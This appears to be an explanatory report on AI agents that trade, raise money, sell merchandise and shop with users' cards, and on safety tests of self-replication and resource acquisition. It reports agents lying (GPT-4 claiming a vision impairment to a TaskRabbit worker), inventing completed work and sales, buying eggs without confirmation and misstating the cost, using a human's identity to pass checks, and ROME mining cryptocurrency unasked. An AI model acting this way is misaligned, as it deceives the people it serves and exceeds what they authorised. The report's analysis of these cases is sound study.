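Trading is a simpler test than running a shop, because a trader needs no customers, products or deliveries. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising (a long position) or falling (a short one). They could also use leverage to take positions larger than their deposits. With leverage of 20, a $1,000 deposit supports a $20,000 position, and a 5% move against it wipes out the deposit.

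According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software sent each model the same prompt every two to three minutes, with prices and technical indicators for six coins and the state of its own account. The models saw no news. Each replied with an action, the size and leverage of the trade, a short justification and an exit plan, and the software executed the trade without human approval. Nof1 chose Hyperliquid partly because outsiders can verify that each trade took place there. It also displayed the models' messages on its website, so the public could compare the trades with the stated reasons.

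The contest, called Alpha Arena, ran from October 18 to November 3. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances, from Nof1's founder:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
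| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse figures, which may be why Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

The two models that made money were Chinese, and the four that lost money were American. Jiemian reported this contrast in its headline, *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. If the ranking had been random, the two Chinese models would have taken the top two places one time in 15.

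### Why 17 days cannot separate skill from luck

In one trade that Nof1 published in detail, on October 19, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth $67,000, or about 6.5 times its balance. It planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000, for a profit of about $1,840, or fell to $106,361, for a loss of about $1,030. Over the next 16 hours it reconsidered the position 443 times and kept it each time, until the price reached $111,000.

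A random trade could have ended the same way, so the result may not reflect patience. The price had to rise by $2,974 before it fell by $1,665. If it was equally likely to move up or down at every moment, it would do so 36% of the time (1,665 / (1,665 + 2,974)). Shortly before the sale, Claude's account was up 23% since the start of the contest, but two weeks later it was down 42%.

The other leaders' results changed as quickly. Around October 27, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. For *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. In about 10% of runs, it did as well as the best model at that point. With six contestants, the chance that at least one would do so well by luck would be 47% if their results were independent (1 − 0.9⁶), but it is somewhat lower because they were all trading the same coins.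 Ross concluded from the final results that none of the models had done better than random trading.

A good trader would not have stood out in 17 days either. A trader who gains 20% in an average year, with luck typically moving the yearly result up or down by 20 percentage points, would have a good record for a professional fund. The expected gain grows in proportion to time, but the effect of luck grows only with its square root, because good and bad days partly cancel out. After 17 days, or 0.047 years, the expected gain is 0.9% and the typical effect of luck is 4.3 percentage points. This trader would finish ahead about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no skill and no fees. It would take four years for the expected gain to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

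Nof1 argues that leverage speeds up outcomes and therefore learning. But tenfold leverage multiplies the expected gain and the effect of luck by the same amount, so the results are no better as evidence of skill. It also adds the risk that a trader will lose the deposit before a correct judgment pays off.

Nof1 acknowledged most of this. It did not expect any model to do well, warned that early success might be luck, and listed small samples and the short contest among the flaws. It was more interested in the models' habits, which a short trial can measure much better than profit because each model makes thousands of decisions. For example, Claude almost never bet on a price falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. A habit like Claude's can decide a short contest, since it pays off when the market rises. Nof1 also found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt greatly affected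 the models' behavior, so giving every model the same prompt may still favor some of them.

A trader whose bets are large enough to lose more than half of an account in 17 days is taking far too much risk, whether or not its predictions are good.

### Later contests

Nof1 held another season from November 20 to December 3, 2025, this time with US shares. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that used the data, lists eight models, among them Qwen3 Max, DeepSeek and a new Grok 4.20. The news site Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 won with a return of 12.11%, but also that it finished with $14,673, which would be a return of 47%.

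Both figures may be correct. According to Aigazine, the contest used $320,000, enough for 32 accounts of $10,000, or four per model. In that case, the $14,673 was probably from Grok's best account and the 12.11% was the average across Grok's four accounts. The best of 32 accounts will usually look impressive even if none of the models has any skill, so the average is the better figure to quote.

The first season's winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, each lost about 40% this time, with balances of $5,953 and $5,940 shortly after the contest ended. The simpler explanation is that the first season's ranking was mostly luck, although a model could in principle be good at trading crypto and bad at trading shares.

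In 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school had ten models trade currencies in live markets, a project described in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* The models chose their own strategies. According to the university, a Qwen model was again ahead after six weeks, with a gain of nearly 10%, and DeepSeek was last, with a loss of 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, but DeepSeek and Claude lost money.

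Qwen's two first places in three contests are weak evidence of a talent for trading. With so few contests, it isn't unusual for one of the regular entrants to win twice, and the 40% loss came between the two wins. Six weeks is also still a very short time in which to judge a trader. For the good trader in the example above, the expected gain over that time would be 2.3% and the typical effect of luck 6.8%, so most of a 10% gain would come from luck.

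## Long-running observation: the Agent Village's fundraising and purchases

Most of the business and trading trials lasted days or weeks, but the Agent Village, or AI Village, has been running since April 2025. Its agents have raised money for charity twice, collecting $1,984 in 2025 and $510 a year later, when the agents were more capable. The donations went straight to the charities, so the agents never held the money. The agents also sold T-shirts and stickers, but there is no reliable record of them buying anything.

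### How the Village works

The project comes from AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, and Willison traces it to a non-profit called Sage. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* that the idea came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving each of 100 agents a computer and streaming everything they did.

AI Digest started the Agent Village with four agents. Each had its own computer, which it operated by clicking and typing as a person would, and they shared a chat room that viewers could join. Anyone can replay the sessions on the website and read the agents' reasoning and memory files. This record is unusually open, but the first fundraiser alone produced 60 hours of video on five channels, so AI Digest used AI models to summarize the footage.

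### The 2025 fundraiser

On April 2, 2025, AI Digest told the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. They worked on 30 days through May 9, for about two hours each day. They picked Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, and raised $300 in the first week, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*. Their fundraising page for the charity eventually brought in $1,481. Some European supporters could not donate through that page, Claude Sonnet explained in *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, so the agents opened a second one for Malaria Consortium. It raised $503.

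Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents achieved much less. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit, which suspended its account for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours. The Claude models refused to tick boxes labeled "I am not a robot", and all the agents had trouble sharing files. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to. A person then pointed out that the address didn't exist.

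People intervened often. AI Digest urged the agents to stop writing progress trackers, told GPT-4.1 to go to sleep because it was hindering the other agents, and replaced three of the four models. It also had to moderate the chat, where viewers had distracted the agents with cat videos and inspired them to try to set up an OnlyFans page.

The agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* (2025), reported 17 supporters for the first charity, 9 for the second, and donations totaling 28% of the $7,000 target. It also wrongly stated that $100 would protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. At its own figure of $1 per child, the number should have been 100. The agents seem to have divided by $1.50, the price they gave for a round of malaria treatment.

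According to the organizers, computing and infrastructure cost about $3,700 a month, so the campaign cost more than twice as much as it raised. They were testing what the agents could do, not proposing a cheap way to raise money.

### The 2026 repeat

For the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest gave the agents the same goal again. They chose Doctors Without Borders and opened a page on the donation site Every.org with a target of $5,000. Their output was much more impressive than the year before. AI Digest lists a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem set to unlock at $500. But by April 7 the campaign had raised only $115 from three supporters, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026).

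Three days later the agents thought they had beaten the previous year's record. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, the agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro celebrated a total of $235. The $232 figure came from a page by one of the earlier agents, and the previous year's real total was more than eight times as high. Binksmith, who helps run the Village, corrected them on April 14. gemini-3-1-pro (2026) then published a correction, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*.

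The agents also faced a new rule requiring approval before they contacted anyone who hadn't asked to hear from them, because of what agents in the Village had done in late 2025. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes about 300 emails that Claude agents tried to send to charities and games journalists, most of which contained false claims. At Christmas, agents sent unsolicited thank-you notes, which some recipients regarded as spam. In the 2026 campaign, a bug in the new approval tool lost all of the first day's requests. A later post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), mentions several requests still waiting for an answer.

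### Why the more capable agents raised less

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the smaller amount raised mainly to a drop in human interest. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, but the chat was now closed to them, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

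| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Agents on the campaign | Four at a time | About four, later six |
| Village chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | No approval rule | Approval required |

The amount an agent raises depends on how many people see its appeal, what share of them give and how much each gives, so a more persuasive campaign can raise less money. For example, if 5,000 people see one campaign and 0.5% of them give $80 each, it raises $2,000. If a second campaign persuades 1% of viewers to give the same amount, but only 1,000 people see it, it raises $800.

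Donors' interest in the agents themselves makes the totals even harder to interpret. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), one donor told the agents "You guys are precious!!" and another called them "trailblazers of a great experiment". Few of the visible messages mention the charity. The money came partly from attention to the AI, as did Truth Terminal's fortune and some of the café's early sales, so a person with the same page and skill might have raised less.

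Tekofsky's explanation is plausible, but the figures support it less clearly than the drop in the total suggests. Most of the drop came from people giving smaller amounts. The number of supporters also fell from 26 to 17, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five if each of the 43 supporters had been equally likely to give to either campaign. The average gift fell by 61%, and one or two generous viewers in 2025 could account for much of that. Lower interest might also have led people to give less, but there is no way to tell without a list of individual gifts.

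The false record could also have hurt the campaign, because agents that think they have already won may try less hard. It probably did not hurt much, since fundraising did not speed up after the correction. The agents raised about $300 in the 12 days before it ($25 a day) and about $210 in the ten days or so after it ($21 a day).

Kozobarich, an outside observer, puts more of the blame on the agents in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. They worried that people wouldn't trust an AI with donations, so they put more effort into making the campaign verifiable than into reaching donors. The approval rule made outreach harder, but they also hesitated to open social media accounts. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until a viewer told it otherwise. The same viewer reported broken links and suggested making a game, so the agents still had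 some human help after the chat was closed.

Promotion to other AIs also had a little success. One donation came with a message from a Claude agent and its user, who had met the Village's agents through an earlier project.

The two campaigns cannot show which explanation is right, because the models, charity, donation site, chat, outreach rules and public mood all changed between them, and any of these could have affected the total. Tekofsky likewise compares the Village to anthropology rather than a lab experiment. A better test would run the 2025 and 2026 models at the same time, under the same rules, and send each visitor to one team's page at random. That would keep the audience the same, so a large enough difference in donations would reflect the agents' work.

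### Money the agents never held

Donors paid JustGiving or Every.org, which passed the money to the charity. Every.org's form for starting a fundraiser, as shown on the page *Helen Keller International*, includes a warning to the creator that "you will not have access" to the funds. An agent could therefore write the appeal and share the link, but it could not hold the donations or decide how they were spent. It had even less control over the money than GPT-4 had in HustleGPT, where Fall had promised to make the purchases the model proposed.

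This arrangement prevents anyone from tricking the agent into giving the donations away, as happened with Freysa's prize pool, but an agent can still mislead donors. The viewer who helped with the 2026 campaign complained that its thank-you letter generator felt like lying, because the agents hadn't written the letters.

### The merchandise contest

On June 26, 2025, AI Digest told four agents to open competing merchandise stores and said the most profitable would win. The agents sold mainly through Printful, which makes each item after a customer orders it, so they needed no money for stock. They had no advertising budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents used Binksmith's details where a site required a verified human, and that viewers solved some of the CAPTCHAs.

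Viewers also gave the agents fake market news, such as a 9,872% surge in goldfish. Gemini dropped its design of a neural network blooming like a flower and drew a Japanese bear instead, because someone had claimed that bears were subsidized. AI Digest then closed the chat to viewers partway through the contest.

When it ended, Binksmith checked the Printful accounts and posted the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). The last column is based on AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, which summarizes the contest based on what the agents believed at the time.

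| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Orders in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 8 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 0 |

Together the stores made a profit of $255 on revenue of $979. Running the agents for the 20 days of the contest would have cost about $2,500 at $3,700 a month, or about ten times the profit.

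Three of the four agents were wrong about their own sales. A tendency to boast might explain Opus's error, but not why o3 and Gemini missed sales they had made. Binksmith thought that Opus had misread the website and that the other two hadn't looked at their orders recently. The AI model that wrote the summary repeated all three errors and also stated that Gemini never listed a product. So an AI's summary of another agent's work isn't independent evidence if it relies on that agent's statements. A seller's account with a company like Printful is much better evidence.

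The agents also misled customers and readers. Opus advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, which o3 investigated and debunked in an article. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending marketing emails and setting up Instagram and Google pages for its store, until a fan pointed out that none of this had happened. Gemini later wrote that its store opened just before the deadline, but an editor's note corrects this to 13 days before the end.

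Sales, like donations, were an imperfect test of the agents' ability, because some customers bought things to support the experiment. AI Village, the project's blog, acknowledges in its review of 2025 that viewers were often the customers. One viewer bought a shirt they couldn't wear because the agent offered only size XS.

After the contest, Gemini tried to price shirts below what Printful charged to make them. The website blocked it from continuing, which Gemini reported as a bug. Claudius had no such safeguard when it sold metal cubes at a loss in Anthropic's office.

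### Imaginary budgets and real pizza

Binksmith's launch post mentions giving the agents access to money only as a future idea, but in 2025 they sometimes acted as if they already had it. AI Digest's timeline for May mentions "imaginary credit cards", and the blog's review lists a budget among the resources that o3 made up. Later that year, AI Digest stepped in to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading an experiment's volunteers about whether they would be paid. So an agent without a budget can still make promises that somebody else has to keep or withdraw.

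The agents came closest to buying something in June 2025, when they organized a reading of their interactive story in Dolores Park in San Francisco. About 25 people attended. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) records that free pizzas "mysteriously" arrived while the agents were still working out how to order them. It doesn't identify the buyer, but a person almost certainly paid.

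## User and press reports: assistants given payment cards

AI companies now offer shopping assistants to the general public, and most of the evidence about them comes from news stories and users' posts. These agents usually spend the user's own money, and the user may not have intended to run an experiment. In one case, an agent bought groceries with a journalist's card without asking him, four months before the free pizzas arrived in Dolores Park.

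### The $31 eggs

In early 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own browser to do tasks on websites, and described the test in the Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He told Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, gave it his address, and logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards.

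Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to February 7.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, including $3 for priority delivery that nobody had asked for. Operator then reported the total as $19.68. On Mercato, four dozen eggs would have met the order minimum and cost $23.96 before delivery.

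OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, which should have limited its spending authority to payments the user had approved. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that this wasn't the only case. It also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

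The second promise suggests that the model had to recognize when to ask. If so, the safeguard could fail whenever the model misjudged the situation. A limit outside the model, such as a card with only $20 on it, would have blocked the order. Fowler's instructions were slightly ambiguous, since he had invited Operator to fill a cart to see the price, but that was a good reason for Operator to ask before paying.

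### Authorised payments and wanted payments

Instacart had no reason to doubt the order, which came from Fowler's account and used his saved card. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

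The problem arises because permission to use an account usually outlasts any single task. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, giving it an access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works, and the retailer never sees the instruction not to buy. A bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

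Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and sets limits that the retailer checks before completing the sale. In the shirt example, the record would forbid buying, so the order would fail. Google's AP2 already does part of this with signed mandates. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but not expressly require records that connect across companies.

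Even a complete chain of records would show only that the agent was allowed to pay, not that it bought what the user wanted. Suppose a user wants two heads of garlic and has signed a mandate for up to $100 of groceries a week. If the agent orders $30 worth of garlic, the payment is still authorised, because the signature is genuine and the order is within the limit.

A signature on the final cart is better evidence of what the user wanted than one given in advance, because she had a chance to notice the garlic. An advance signature covers any purchase within the limits. Narrower limits would help, but if the user has to specify every item and quantity, the agent saves her little work.

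A user may also be happy with a payment they didn't authorise. The agent that ignored the instruction not to buy might have picked a shirt the user loved. Few people would report that as a failure, even though the agent would have disobeyed in the same way.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic gave agents much more freedom in a week-long market for employees' belongings at its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval.

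The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods. The agents never held the money, because Anthropic gave each person a gift card afterwards for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. But they could commit their owners to a purchase, which Claudius could not do when it bought stock for Anthropic's shop.

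Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, without telling participants which one was real. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The table shows how much better Opus did. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

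| Measure | Advantage of Opus | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |

A gap of about $2.50 is substantial when the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no measurable difference, so people with the weaker model probably could not have closed the gap that way.

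People made about five deals each in the real market. At that rate, having Haiku would have cost someone roughly $14, not counting the deals it failed to make. Nobody lost this money, because the real market was one of the two that used only Opus.

Anthropic also concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but its survey was too small to establish this. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That difference could be due to chance. But if 61% of people really prefer the Opus results, as in this sample, a survey of 28 would detect the preference only about one time in six, and detecting it reliably would take about 170 people.

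In the real market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard he probably didn't need, since he already had the same model. He had agreed to let the agent buy without asking, and the short interview evidently hadn't covered what he owned. Another agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls after its owner, Mikaela, told it to buy itself a gift for less than $5.

### Personal agents in 2026

Purchases that go well rarely make the news, but some users write about them. *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed* (Loosemore, 2026) describes buying a new blade for a hand saw. Loosemore couldn't remember the brand of the toolkit or the type of saw, so he gave access to his email to Instinct, an agent he describes as "the one I distrust least". Instinct identified the blade and bought it through Shopify. The post includes a photograph of the blade.

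Loosemore had first set up a temporary virtual debit card linked to a savings pot containing £20, so he could have lost £20 at most if the agent had bought the wrong blade. The card did not limit what the agent could do with his email.

In an experiment, the mathematician Hannah Fry and two engineers gave a real credit card to Cass, an agent built on OpenClaw, the same software that ran Lobstar Wilde. De Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that Cass spent $100 trying to buy paperclips and could not get past the CAPTCHAs. A caller also tricked it into revealing passwords and the keys to online services. A spending cap would have limited the loss on the card but not the harm from the stolen passwords, which can give access to other accounts.

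Some reported purchases were less autonomous than their headlines suggest. In March 2026 the artist Ryan Seslow announced in *My AI Agent Bought My Own Digital Product* that his agent had bought a $49 set of graphics from his own website, with "No human in the checkout loop". The agent found the product, created the order, requested a quote and checked that the payment had arrived, but Seslow (2026) writes later in the post that he sent the money by hand from his Coinbase account.

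The post links to the blockchain record of the $49 payment, but only Seslow's admission shows who made it. He deserves credit for including that admission, particularly since he was offering to build the same system for other artists.

In November 2026 an agent in a UK trial paid for nine pizzas directly from a bank account, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. This shows that the payment method works, but a trial that a company sets up and announces is weak evidence about ordinary use.

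### A $3,000 purchase with nothing to check

In early 2026 a story spread online about an agent that had spent $3,000 on its user's card without permission. The story didn't identify the user or the merchant, and it included no receipt. In a similar story, an agent told to find learning materials on machine learning spent more than $8,000 on courses. The only source is an unidentified forum post. These could be two events, one event that people exaggerated as they retold it, or jokes that people took seriously.

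Such a purchase is possible, since Fowler's agent also had access to saved cards and bought something he hadn't asked for. But a plausible story is also easy to invent, and one about an AI emptying a credit card gets a lot of attention. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people can also post through scripts, a bot claimed to have taken over a credit card. The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked* reports that users then noticed the card number was invalid.

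In *My favorite OpenClaw thread this week*, Winstand retells an anonymous Reddit post about an agent that had bought groceries every week for three months, then ordered 40 heads of garlic. It had apparently selected 2 kg instead of two heads, which fits the quantity, since a head of garlic weighs about 50 grams. The post also mentions the weeks when nothing went wrong, which someone inventing a disaster would have less reason to do. The account is second-hand and its original source is anonymous. Anonymity alone is not a reason to dismiss it, though, and it describes a specific error that other people can look for in their own agents.

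The $3,000 story includes no such detail. A card statement with the merchant's name and the date would make it worth investigating, and confirmation from the merchant would make it a documented case. Until someone produces both, it shouldn't count as an example of what agents have done. News articles that repeat the story add no evidence unless their reporters have checked it.

### Who paid

| Purchase | Amount | Who bore the cost |
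|---|---|---|
| Eggs | $31.43 | The user, who mentions no refund |
| Duplicate snowboard | Not published | The user, through a smaller gift card from Anthropic |
| Saw blade | £20 at most | The user, who got what he wanted |
| Attempt to buy paperclips | $100 | Presumably Fry or her team |
| Graphics | $49 | Nobody, since the artist paid himself |
| Garlic | Unknown | Presumably the user |
| Viral story | $3,000 | Unknown, if it happened at all |

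No AI company, shop or bank is known to have covered any of these costs. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks treat an agent like a person the customer has lent a card to, so they consider a payment authorised even if the agent buys the wrong thing. According to the article, American Express was the only card provider offering protection against agents' mistakes in November 2026. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that major US banks warned customers that month that they would not be protected if an agent made a mistake or someone hacked it.

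A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on the company best able to fix the software. The argument fits the egg purchase well but is harder to apply to the snowboard, because that agent did not exceed its instructions.

Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and other organizations have proposed a scheme for sharing the risk, called the Agentic Risk Standard. As Lichtenberg describes it, an escrow account would hold the provider's fee until the agent had delivered. If an agent needed the user's money in advance, the provider would have to post collateral, and an insurer could promise, for a premium, to repay the user.

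To set that premium, an insurer would need to know how often agents fail. If the average loss is $50, the premium has to be at least 5 cents an order when one order in 1,000 goes wrong, and at least $2.50 when one in 20 does.

### Why news stories give no error rate

Press reports cannot show how often agents make wrong purchases, because people report surprises. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) says that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the Black Friday weekend of 2026. If the average order was $50, that is 400,000 orders. An error rate of 1% would mean 4,000 wrong purchases, and a rate of 0.01% would mean 40. A few embarrassing news stories would be consistent with either rate, since most people who receive the wrong item just return it or keep it.

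*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that they succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best agents, from Google and Meta, reached 82%, and a Claude agent came third with 76%. Visa sells payment services for agents, so it had little to gain from making them look unreliable.

The test was deliberately difficult. Another AI agent played the customer and volunteered only some of its requirements, such as compatibility with a child's game console, so the shopping agent had to ask for the rest. Finding a particular saw blade for a user is an easier task. In some of the failures, the agent never suggested a suitable product, which would have wasted a real customer's time but not their money.

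## Safety tests and training logs: AI systems acquiring resources

Researchers running safety tests can record every attempt, unlike reporters. Most of these tests examine whether a model can acquire money or computing power when told to. They provide little evidence about whether it would do so unasked, because the prompt supplies the goal. The best-known evidence of a model acquiring resources unasked comes from the training logs of ROME, whose developers found it mining cryptocurrency on their servers.

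### GPT-4 with a small budget

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this agent, with a cloud server and a small amount of money, could make more money, set up copies of itself and protect itself against being shut down. ARC found it ineffective at all three.

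In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The agent had no tool for using websites, so a researcher operated the browser on its instructions. GPT-4 also had a human helper in Fall's HustleGPT project.

ARC did not train the model further for the task or test the final version. A more determined attempt might have gone better, even in 2023.

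### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test the skills an AI would need to spread on its own. The AI would have to obtain resources, copy its own model files, install them on new computers and keep running there. The five models in the first study could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks that banks and some cloud companies require.

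In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model meets it with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt (1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 50%). Ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, which is easy to retry, but not for submitting a forged identity document, which could get an account banned.

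Scores then rose quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that the two best models succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. Completing the tasks in sequence is harder than passing each one separately. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would finish all four only about 13% of the time.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test built by Andon Labs, covers only the business side of acquiring resources. It gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds wholesalers online and orders by email, and another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies. A second agent stands in for the person who would stock the machine and collect the cash.

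The simulation uses a formula to calculate sales. Each product has a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which determines how sharply sales fall when the price goes up. If a drink normally sells ten a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%, the machine would sell seven a day at $2.40. If the drink costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit would fall from $10 to $9.80. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products.

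Backlund and Petersson scored agents on net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more than $500 in cash. Most of the apparent gains were in unsold stock.

Sonnet's worst run ended with no sales and $476. Failures usually began when an agent assumed a delivery had arrived, found nothing to put in the machine and did not check again later. In one such run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier with legal action on one second's notice over goods that had already arrived.

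Limited memory doesn't seem to explain the agents' breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and a weaker model did worse when it had more memory.

### From $500 to $15,500

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Andon Labs made the suppliers less reliable after its experience with real vending machines. Some try to cheat the agent, and others go out of business. Customers also demand refunds. GPT-6.2 Astra won MMM-Bench by doing nothing, but an agent that did nothing in Vending-Bench 2 would run out of money after 250 days.

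Inc. reports final balances of about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance.

The agents in this simulation can easily pay for their own computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that computing for a simulated year cost $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. After subtracting computing costs and the initial $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800. Unlike the simulated vending machine, which always has customers, the 15 real businesses in MMM-Bench had to find their own, and all of them lost money even before computing costs.

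A high balance also doesn't show that an AI model is the best tool for the job. *AutoVend* (2026) gave agents 20 simulated machines with a shared warehouse and charged them for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

Some models recognize that they are being tested. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). This did not help it much, and it came 12th. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, and it ordered too little to get wholesale prices. The suspicion was largely correct, but the model still needed to replace any supplier that went bankrupt in the simulation. Its score may therefore understate how well it would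 run a business it believed was real.

### Cartels and invented quotes

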